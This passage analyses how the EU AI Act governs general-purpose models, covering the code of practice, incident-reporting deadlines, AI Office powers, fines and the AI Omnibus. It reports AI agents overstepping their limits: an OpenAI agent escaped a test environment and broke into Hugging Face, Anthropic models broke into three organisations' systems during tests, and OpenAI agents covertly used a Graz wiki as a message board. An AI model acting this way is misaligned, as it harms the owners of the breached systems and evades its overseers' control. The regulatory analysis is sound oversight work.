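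Evaluators also need enough access to a model to test it rigorously, and developers have often limited that access. The code entitles them to adequate time, information and computing power, and where appropriate to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. After release, the provider has to give a suitable number of evaluators free access and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules on responsible testing. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

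Whether providers follow these rules is a separate matter. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office's first formal requests for information, sent in August 2026, covered independent external evaluation among other subjects.

### When something goes wrong

The code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed periods, which run from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved.

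| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

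A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report, and the code allows late reports only in exceptional circumstances. The code adds the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, because the Act's definition of a serious incident, as adopted in 2024, does not list them. Such breaches can be serious, as when an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American AI platform, in July 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

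Suppose the model in the earlier example has been on the market for two weeks. On Monday 1 March 2027, the provider discovers that criminals have used it to break into a hospital's network and copy patient records. This is a serious cybersecurity breach, so the first report is due by Saturday 6 March. The code gives these periods in days but others in business days, so weekends presumably count. If the provider has used the 15-day delay for its model report, the AI Office may not have the full test results yet.

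On 3 March, the hospital tells the provider that the attack has also permanently destroyed the system that runs its operating theatres. If this counts as an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider has two days to report it. Read literally, the rule counts those days from 1 March, when the provider learned of its model's part in the incident, so the report is due immediately. It would be more sensible to count from when the provider learned of the disruption, which would make the report due by 5 March. The wording is unclear on this point, so a cautious provider would report on 3 March.

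If the provider reports on 5 March, it has to give the dates, the victims and the harm, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's role, its response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. It can leave the root cause for later.

On 10 March, the provider learns that a patient has died because surgeons had to postpone an operation. The model contributed only indirectly, but the code covers indirect involvement, so the provider has until 20 March to report the death.

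The provider must provide an update at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, so updates are due by 2 April and 30 April. It finishes its corrective measures on 10 May, and the final report, including the root cause analysis, is due within 60 days, by 9 July. An incident counts as resolved once the provider has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the related systemic risks. The provider is the first to judge whether it has done this, so it has some influence over when the 60 days begin.

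The Commission published a template for serious incident reports in November 2025, according to MLex (2025). But Freshfields points out that the Commission's draft guidance on what counts as a serious incident applies only to high-risk AI systems, not to the Article 55 duty. Providers could therefore still disagree over whether an event is serious enough to report.

### What a signature changes

Providers must comply with Article 55 whether or not they sign the code, which is voluntary. The European Commission says it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. In practice, it may still have to meet the code's standards, because the code also informs how the Commission assesses these alternatives, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models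 under the EU AI Act*, a report by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

Signing the code also does not guarantee that a provider is complying with the Act. Samwald and colleagues write that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company could follow every measure in the code and still lose a dispute with the AI Office over Article 55.

The code's status comes from Article 56, which has the AI Office encourage and facilitate such codes. On 1 August 2025, the Commission issued an opinion that the code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports. The AI Board, which represents the member states, also endorsed the code.

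As adopted in 2024, Article 56 also lets the Commission approve a code through an implementing act (a binding measure that puts a law into effect), which gives the code "general validity" within the EU. If a code is not ready in time, or the AI Office finds it inadequate, the Commission can instead set common rules for meeting Articles 53 and 55.

The Commission has probably used neither tool. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*, a law firm's note, treats the endorsement of August 2025 as having given the code general validity, but the Commission describes the code only as an adequate voluntary tool. Finding a code adequate is separate from formally approving it. The Commission found a sister code on labelling AI-generated content adequate in July 2026, and Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* explains that formal approval by implementing act could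 still follow. Common rules for general-purpose models are even less likely, because the AI Office would first have to find the existing code inadequate. A partner that relies on either tool should check the current text of Article 56, since the AI Omnibus amended the Act in 2026.

The EU can promise that every provider in the stricter tier must report serious incidents without undue delay, but not that every provider will report a breach within five days, because a company that hasn't signed the code could propose a different deadline and try to persuade the AI Office that it is adequate.

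### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (version of 9 September 2026) lists 21 signatories. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. The others are IBM, ServiceNow, Cohere, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta has refused to sign, and Soares confirmed at the end of July 2026 that this had not changed.

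In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 signatories to the code. By September, eight of them were no longer on the list and AI Studio Delta had joined it. The eight, which include Accexible and Lawise, are not well-known frontier developers, so the change matters little for systemic risk. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of another signatory.

A more serious gap is that some leading developers have not signed the code. The Future of Life Institute (2025) assessed eight developers against the code's rule on external evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (through Google) have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not signed. Article 55 still applies to them if their models fall into the stricter tier and are on the EU market, but the AI Office has to assess their methods without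 a signed code as a starting point.

There were also no reports of a revised code by early December. The chairs had asked for regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The July 2025 text still stands. When it was written, the chairs named OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus as examples of the most advanced models. Much of the text should stay current, because it repeatedly requires "state-of-the-art" methods rather than particular tests. The Commission also interprets the code through guidance and a taskforce of signatories chaired by the AI Office. This is quicker than redrafting, but a foreign government may find it harder to follow.

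### Who decides how much risk is too much

Under the code, each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One considers a model too dangerous if it gives a biology graduate useful help with a pathogen, the other only if it can guide a novice from start to finish. Given the same test result, the first company could withhold its model and the second could release its own, even though both would have a framework, measurable tiers and a safety margin. GovAI finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks, and that different methods and baselines make their results hard to compare.

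A company's decision on its thresholds isn't final. The AI Office can question them in what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, and if those fail, the Commission can require safeguards or order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The code also requires a provider to justify its tiers in writing, and "appropriate" measures must suit the purpose of reducing systemic risk. A company with much weaker tiers than its competitors would need a strong justification for them.

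This is a good answer to the charge that companies can do as they like, but a weaker one for a government that wants to know in advance how much danger the EU will tolerate. The AI Office can object to a company's threshold, but the code has no common threshold to replace it with. Comparing companies also helps less if they all relax their standards together, because the code defines best practice by what providers themselves accept. The requirement to use the state of the art, which goes beyond best practice, gives some protection against this, but experts can agree on the best way to measure a danger and still disagree about how much of it to accept.

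Timing is also a problem. The AI Office normally sees a provider's thresholds before release, but it may not receive the evidence that the model meets them until the day of release, or up to 15 business days later. A provider can also revise its framework shortly before a launch and send the new version within five business days, by which time the model may be out. Recalling a model does very little once thousands of people have downloaded it, though it works reasonably well for a model on the provider's own servers.

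## What the AI Office can do and has done

If dialogue with a company fails, the AI Office has to rely on the powers in Articles 88 to 94 and 101 of the Act, which range from asking questions to taking a model off the EU market. A foreign government that relies on an EU promise needs to know how strong these powers are and whether the Commission uses them.

### From a question to a recall

| Step | When the Commission can take it | What protects the provider |
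|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and expert alerts (Articles 89 and 90) | At any time | The provider does not yet have to do anything |
| Request for information (Article 91) | To assess compliance, or when the scientific panel asks for it with good reasons | The request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | When the information it has is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | The Commission must consult the AI Board first, and the provider can object to an evaluator who lacks independence |
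| Required measures (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate | The provider can offer commitments of its own in a dialogue |
| Fine (Article 101) | When the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | The provider can see the findings, reply to them and go to court |

The Commission can evaluate a systemic-risk model without first requesting information, and it can fine a company without first ordering it to do anything. But it must evaluate a model before it can order the company to reduce a risk.

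The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists several channels through which the AI Office receives information. People who work with a provider can report violations through a whistleblower tool, and firms that build on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel. The public complaint tool covers only AI systems that the office supervises, so the list includes no dedicated channel for someone outside the industry who finds a dangerous flaw in a model.

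A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also send the office a "qualified alert" under Article 90, as adopted in 2024, when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk tier.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the AI Office can ask a provider for the documents it has to keep and any other information the office needs to assess compliance. The article does not fix a deadline, so the Commission sets one in each request. A provider's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is wrong.

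An evaluation is more intrusive. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the office may conduct one only to assess a provider's compliance when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the panel. The words "in particular" mean that the office can investigate without an alert.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) sets out how much access to a model the Commission can demand. The Commission can ask for source code, parameters, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs, as well as every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider may also have to switch off its logs of what the testers do, which stops it from learning their questions and preparing the next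 model for them. On paper, this is far more access than developers usually give outside evaluators.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, including members of the scientific panel. In judging their independence, it must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, though such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. The requirement is sensible but awkward, because the people who know how to test frontier models have often done so for the companies that build them.

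### The missing order

*Article 93* of the AI Act lets the European Commission order a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but its list of measures oddly does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern about it.

If a provider's own documents show that it has no serious protection against misuse of its model for cyber-attacks, the Commission can fine it for breaching Article 55. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model, since Article 93 does not make these measures depend on an evaluation. But it cannot order the provider to add the protection until someone has evaluated the model. A recall without an evaluation would be hard to defend in court as proportionate, so the AI Office will probably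 need to test the model before it imposes any serious measure.

If a provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. It can reopen the matter if the provider breaks them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their conduct.

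The implementing regulation adds interim measures for emergencies. The Commission can block a model from the market before it opens proceedings if the matter is urgent, there is a risk of serious damage (to health, for example), and the evidence at first sight points to an infringement. This fills part of the gap, since the Commission could act within days. It is also the power that a provider would be most likely to challenge, because the regulation implements parts of the Act that authorise only detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. A provider could argue that an emergency ban needs a basis in the Act itself. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the regulation only settles the timing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026,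 so courts have had little time to consider the point.

### How a fine works

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × turnover and €15 million

The fixed amount of €15 million applies up to a turnover of €500 million, where it equals 3% of turnover. Above that, the percentage applies.

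| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

The formula allows fines that are larger relative to turnover for small developers, since €15 million is 15% of the turnover of the company in the first row. Fines are smaller relative to current turnover for companies that grow quickly. If a developer's turnover rises from €5 billion to €20 billion in a year, a fine during the second year could be at most €150 million, assuming that the "preceding" year is the one before the decision. For comparison, the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act, a law on large online platforms, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

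The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules, for failing to comply with a request for information or answering it wrongly, for ignoring a required measure, and for refusing access to a model. Article 101 sets the same ceiling for all four, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1% or €7.5 million for ignored requests and refused access. Mondaq attributes those figures to a different article, which covers AI system providers who give authorities incorrect information. When setting a fine, the Commission considers how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider has made under the code of practice.

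Before deciding whether to fine a provider, the Commission has to send it the preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes. The provider gets every document the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed, and a few named outside lawyers and experts can normally read the full file if they keep it confidential. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

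The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts the five years. If an infringement ended on 1 March 2027 and the office sent a request about it on 1 March 2030, the Commission would have until 1 March 2035. Further steps could extend this to 1 March 2037 at the latest, not counting time in court.

### The first requests

The AI Office first used its formal powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after receiving them, when it sent requests for information to model providers. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU and saw the process from their side. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that cannot be right for the first requests, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*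 reported on 26 August that the Commission had sent them that week. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions that she wrote about the requests there on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

The AI Office required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. According to Euractiv, the Commission picked companies that had not published the mandatory summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

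The office also asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety. It wanted to know how they protect their models against theft by people or by AI, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outside, and how they monitor a model after release. The code of practice sets fairly concrete standards on these matters, so the office can compare the answers with the code. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report in Arabic, mentions that Chinese companies were among them.

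Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", but the Commission can still fine a model provider for not answering. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 expressly allows a fine for failing to comply with an Article 91 request. Mondaq explains that when the office supervises AI systems, it can send either a simple request, which nobody has to answer, or a formal decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models.

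Article 91 requires the letter to warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but not of fines for giving no answer. A provider that did not reply could therefore claim that it was not even negligent, because it had read "simple" in the title and seen no such warning. This may be why the Commission would, according to Euractiv, send a second request before it fined anyone. Article 101 also gives the Commission no clear power to impose periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company refuses to comply. The article mentions these payments, but the paragraph that creates the power to penalise providers authorises only fines.

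### Warnings and tests

The Commission's tone hardened in September as more incidents involving AI agents came to light. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a small German site's article based on agency reports, describes the sequence. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about this. On 11 September, researchers published details of an attack by OpenAI agents in May on RubyGems, a platform for sharing software.

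The same day, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. The warning had no legal effect. Regnier would not say when OpenAI's incident report had arrived. Outsiders would need that date to judge whether the company had reported "without undue delay". OpenAI's management had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks before confirming the matter publicly.

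The Commission also plans to test models itself. etailment reports that it is building secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. According to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA already had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both. Nothing in these reports suggests that the AI Office compelled this access under Article 92, so the companies probably agreed to it.

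Arab48 reported that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies to its August requests. None of the accounts of the office's work up to Mätzler's article of 2 December mentions a formal evaluation, a required measure or a fine. This is stronger evidence that there were no fines or recalls than that there were no evaluations, because the Commission could test a model for weeks without announcing it, whereas customers would notice if a major model disappeared from the EU market.

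### Is dialogue enough?

Shortly before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups asked von der Leyen and Virkkunen in an open letter to use the new tools "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime would be credible only if the Commission imposed penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident.

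The European Commission's note on the new powers calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice". The Commission's choice of which companies to send requests to in August fits this policy. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider received one because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them for months. According to Cornelißen, Regnier likewise indicated that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the office. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI or Anthropic, the companies behind the summer's incidents, received one.

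There is a reasonable case for this approach. In a dialogue, a company may reveal a problem that its lawyers would obscure in a formal reply, and it can fix the problem within days. This also rewards cooperation, as the Commission's guidelines promised signatories of the code. The first months are too short a period to show that the Commission is timid. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as the closest precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the main duties taking effect in August 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

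The most important supervision, of the companies with the most capable models, takes place in private dialogues that foreign governments cannot see. So far, the visible signs that the regulator is working have been formal letters to unnamed companies and a stern press briefing. Binding commitments under Article 93 would be better evidence, because they rest on a formal decision and the Commission can reopen the case if a company breaks them. The Commission had not announced any by early December.

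### What the Act could do about Hugging Face

An OpenAI agent escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face in mid-July 2026. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, complained to Soares that Europe had said nothing about the Hugging Face breach. The timing of the breach makes it a useful test of what the new powers add.

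| What the Commission could do | In July 2026 | From 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Receive incident reports and talk to the provider | Yes | Yes |
| Demand documents and answers | No | Yes |
| Test the model | Only if the provider agreed | Yes, with a fine for refusal |
| Require safeguards or restrict the model | No | Yes, with emergency orders from 10 August |
| Fine the provider | No | Yes |

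In July, the Commission depended on what OpenAI chose to tell it. The Act's duties were already law, and Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the breach under the Act. But if the notification had lacked detail, the AI Office could only have asked for more. Since 2 August, the office has been able to demand, including for events in July, the agent's logs, OpenAI's risk assessment and its account of how the test environment failed.

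A fine for the July events alone would be legally doubtful. EU law does not normally allow a penalty that did not exist when the conduct took place, and the Commission had no power to fine model providers until 2 August. A fine would be easier to defend if the Commission showed that the failure continued after that date, for example because OpenAI was still running the same kind of test with the same weak isolation in September.

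Which models were involved also matters. The duties have applied since August 2025 to models released from then on, but Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If one of the models had never been on the EU market, OpenAI could argue that the Act did not cover it. The dispute in the commentaries over whether the Act covers internal models would then go to court.

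Market powers are also poorly suited to this kind of accident. The agent escaped during the developer's own tests, and recalling a product from European customers would not have stopped it. An order to reduce systemic risk might extend to how a company isolates its tests, but that requires an evaluation first. Otherwise, the Commission can only threaten to keep the company's products out of the EU. This could work well against a company with many European customers, though it would change the company's incentives without directly controlling what happens in its laboratory. Virkkunen was more confident in October, when she said that the EU had enough tools to deal with AI systems out of control and that its rules covered a model's whole life cycle.

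### Staff and expertise

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) gives a nearly identical total of 71 for the two units. Touzet counted only about 35 people on enforcement, probably because she left out most of the safety team. These are small numbers for a body that has to read replies from more than 30 companies, hold dialogues with the leading developers and prepare its own tests. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Omnibus expanded the office's enforcement powers in July, which will bring more work.

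The Commission has proposed 38 more employees, subject to the EU's 2027 budget, and Politis reports that the Commission expects about 40 additional posts in the two units that year. If these are the same posts and the Commission fills them all, the units would grow from 72 people to about 110. According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain considers the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. On these figures, the office would need at least 50 more people after 2027 to meet that recommendation, and the real gap is larger because some people in the two units work on other parts of the Act.

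The scientific panel helps with expertise more than with workload. Its 60 members can send alerts and carry out evaluations, but they had only recently held their first meeting when enforcement began. The Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the verification and control of AI systems, as lead scientific adviser. It is looking to contractors for some of the technical work, and mentions a tender for technical help that includes a separate part on evaluating AI agents.

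The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested frontier models for more than two years, but developers give it access voluntarily and it can't fine those that refuse. The AI Office can demand deeper access than the institute can, but it is still building the facilities to use it. Headcounts would be a poor way to compare them, since many of the AI Office's staff handle documents, copyright and legal procedure. A foreign government that wants to know what a model can do may find the institute the more useful partner for now, but the AI Office is better placed to make a company change its conduct.

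The Commission tells its critics that it is hiring, has scientific support and already gets results through dialogue. Dialogue needs good testers too, because a company that knows its model better than the regulator does can usually explain away a doubtful result. The Commission can buy some of this expertise from outside, but Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The additional posts will not be available before 2027, and developers will have released more models by then.

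## How delay and simplification affect the rules

A commitment on frontier AI may not have to be met for several years, and the EU amended the AI Act before most of it applied. The amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules on high-risk systems but left the duties on general-purpose models almost unchanged. The Commission plans to simplify digital rules further in 2027, so a partner has to consider whether the duties on models will change then.

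### What applies when

The dates below come from the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), as adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, and from the parts of the Act that it does not amend.

| Date | What happens | Changed by the Omnibus? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties start for providers of general-purpose models | No |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine these providers | No |
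| 2 December 2026 | Bans start on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | New |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers must comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 | No |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules start for stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in hiring or border control | Yes, from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules start for high-risk systems in products such as lifts and toys | Yes, from 2 August 2027 |

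Article 111(3) sets the deadline for older models, which include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. The Commission probably can't fine a provider over one of these models until August 2027. This matters less each month, because newer models get no transition period and most users switch to them.

High-risk systems get a much more generous transition. Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Suppose a company first sells a program for screening job applicants in October 2027. Under the original calendar, the program would have had to meet the high-risk rules from the first sale, but the 16-month delay lets the company keep selling the same program more or less indefinitely without meeting them. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

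Article 111(3) has no such exemption for models. The provider of an old model must comply by the deadline even if it never changes the model. If the EU ever postpones the duties for models, a partner should read the transitional clause as carefully as the new date.

### Eight months from proposal to law

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, as part of a larger package on digital rules described in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Commission's main argument was that technical standards were late, and companies with high-risk systems need them to show that they comply. Member states were also late in setting up the authorities and testing bodies that the rules depend on.

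The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start only after it had decided that the standards and guidance were ready. Parliament accepted a delay but refused to make it depend on a Commission decision, as Mandarà and Gogni explain in *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026). Parliament got fixed dates, which make the rules somewhat more stable because another delay needs another law. Under the original proposal, the Commission could have extended the delay by putting off its decision, at least for a while.

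Negotiators had expected to finish in late April 2026 but disagreed over products that already have their own EU safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The dispute did not concern the model rules. The negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have started.

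The whole process took 250 days, even though legislators fast-tracked the law. Pala reported in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (2026) that they did so because industry and member states doubted that companies and regulators would be ready. The 250 days are a rough guide to how much warning a foreign government would get before the EU changed the Act again, though a proposal that only moved one date could pass faster.

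### What the adopted text does to the model rules

The amendments do not change Articles 51 to 55, which define the systemic-risk tier and set out providers' duties. They also leave the Commission's powers over model providers in Articles 88 to 94 and the fines in Article 101 unchanged.

One amendment does affect the code of practice by removing the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act. The European Parliament and Council of the EU explain in the recitals that formal approval is not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity. Instead, the Commission must assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result, and providers can rely on a code it finds adequate. Little changes in practice, since the Commission had apparently never used the power. But a partner can no longer hope that formal approval will give the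 code's fixed reporting deadlines more legal weight. The Commission can still set common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

The legislators also kept the Commission's power to change the systemic-risk threshold by delegated act, which is probably the quickest way to weaken the model rules. If the Commission raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the earlier example would no longer fall under the presumption. The change would take effect without a vote in favour unless Parliament or the Council objected within three months, which they could extend to six. The power runs until August 2029 and is then extended automatically for five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

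Developers are training more and more models above 10^25 FLOP, and at some point many of them will no longer be among the most advanced. Raising the threshold would therefore not necessarily be a concession to industry. To tell whether it was one, a foreign government would have to look at which models dropped out of the tier.

### What else got weaker, and what got stronger

The Omnibus changes the substance of the AI Act as well as its dates, though the changes may turn out to be sensible. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy, only to take measures that support it. The legislators removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems and told the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where other product laws protect people well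 enough to replace parts of the AI Act.

Other amendments make the Act stricter. New bans cover AI systems built to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that can foreseeably be made to do so and lack reasonable safeguards. The issue had become urgent in January 2026, when the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexual images made with its Grok tool, according to *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026).

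The AI Office also gained exclusive responsibility for most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. ChatGPT is one example. The Office is also responsible for AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

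For these systems, the office can inspect business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to keep documents. It can make a company's commitments binding and must publish the decision. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to cooperate. The Act gives the office no comparable inspection power over models, so the office now has stronger powers over a chatbot than over the model behind it.

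The office may use information from an investigation of a system only "for the purpose of this Regulation", which also contains the rules for models. Documents it obtains while inspecting a chatbot could therefore help it supervise the model, although a company might dispute this. An inspection in Dublin would still not give the office access to a laboratory in San Francisco.

Christoph warned in May that the extra responsibilities would worsen the office's staff shortage. The legislators responded with a new clause requiring "adequate resources" for the office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", which means the clause does not guarantee any money.

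### Who asked for what

In early July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission in an open letter to pause the Act for two years, including both the duties on general-purpose models and the high-risk rules. The Commission refused, and the model duties started on 2 August as planned. Mistral went on to sign the code of practice.

Four months later, the Commission proposed one of the two delays the companies had asked for after all, the one for high-risk systems. Virkkunen told reporters that this was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The same article mentions lobbying by large American and European technology firms, and concerns in Washington about cross-border innovation and AI training.

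The member states' concerns seem to have been mostly about readiness and partly of their own making, since the states themselves had to provide several of the things that were missing. Even when enforcement began in August 2026, the European Commission was still reminding them to designate national authorities and give those authorities enough resources. This problem hardly affects the rules for general-purpose models, because the Commission alone enforces them. Model providers also don't have to wait for standards, because the code of practice came out shortly before their duties started.

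US pressure is harder to assess because it concerns EU digital regulation in general. On 23 July 2026, the Commission fined Google for favouring its own services in search results and for restricting app developers in its Play Store. The next day, Donald Trump announced a trade investigation and said he expected a "substantial TARIFF" on the EU, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump says EU to pay ‘very big price’ for Google fine*. His legal basis was Section 301 of the 1974 Trade Act, which lets the US government retaliate against foreign practices it considers discriminatory. He also said the fines would be "entirely reversed".

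The threat has limits. Mason notes in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* that Trump has carried out some of his tariff threats and retreated from others, and that a new investigation would take months. He could instead revive an old investigation into European taxes on digital services. A court can also overturn Section 301 tariffs, according to Engadget's *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*. But the EU has a lot to lose, including the 15% cap on most American tariffs that it negotiated in 2025.

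None of these reports mentions a demand to change the AI Act's model rules. Trump complained about fines on Google, Apple and Amazon, and the fine on Google was imposed under the Digital Markets Act. The Commission's powers over model providers took effect as scheduled, ten days after that fine, and the Commission sent its first formal requests later in August.

This shows some steadiness, but a request for documents gives Washington much less to be angry about than a large fine would. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Google's parent company, Alphabet, under the AI Act would exceed €9 billion, about ten times the July penalty. The Commission would be unlikely to start at the maximum, but the first substantial fine on an American AI developer would still test the EU's resolve as nothing has so far.

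### What is planned for 2027

The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, promises to "further simplify our legislation". The Commission has already proposed 12 omnibus packages in two years and estimates that these and related measures could save €22.3 billion a year in administrative costs. The programme also lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents" that hack other systems among the threats Europe has witnessed, alongside Russian attacks and wildfires. Having named this threat, the Commission would find it awkward to propose weaker safety duties for the developers of such agents, at least while people remember the incidents.

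The programme contains 23 new initiatives, down from 38 in the 2026 programme, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Comisia Europeană*, a Romanian news report. One of them is a package on digital transformation, simplification and copyright, due in the second quarter of 2027. The summary in Update EU's *EU slibuje méně regulací, přesto chystá nové návrhy* (2026) mentions AI in industry, a review of the EU's digital targets, and the protection of human creativity, but not the duties on general-purpose models.

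Two of the duties on every model provider, the copyright policy and the public summary of training content, concern copyright. A new copyright law could change or replace them without affecting the safety duties in Article 55, so it would hardly matter to a partner interested in dangerous capabilities.

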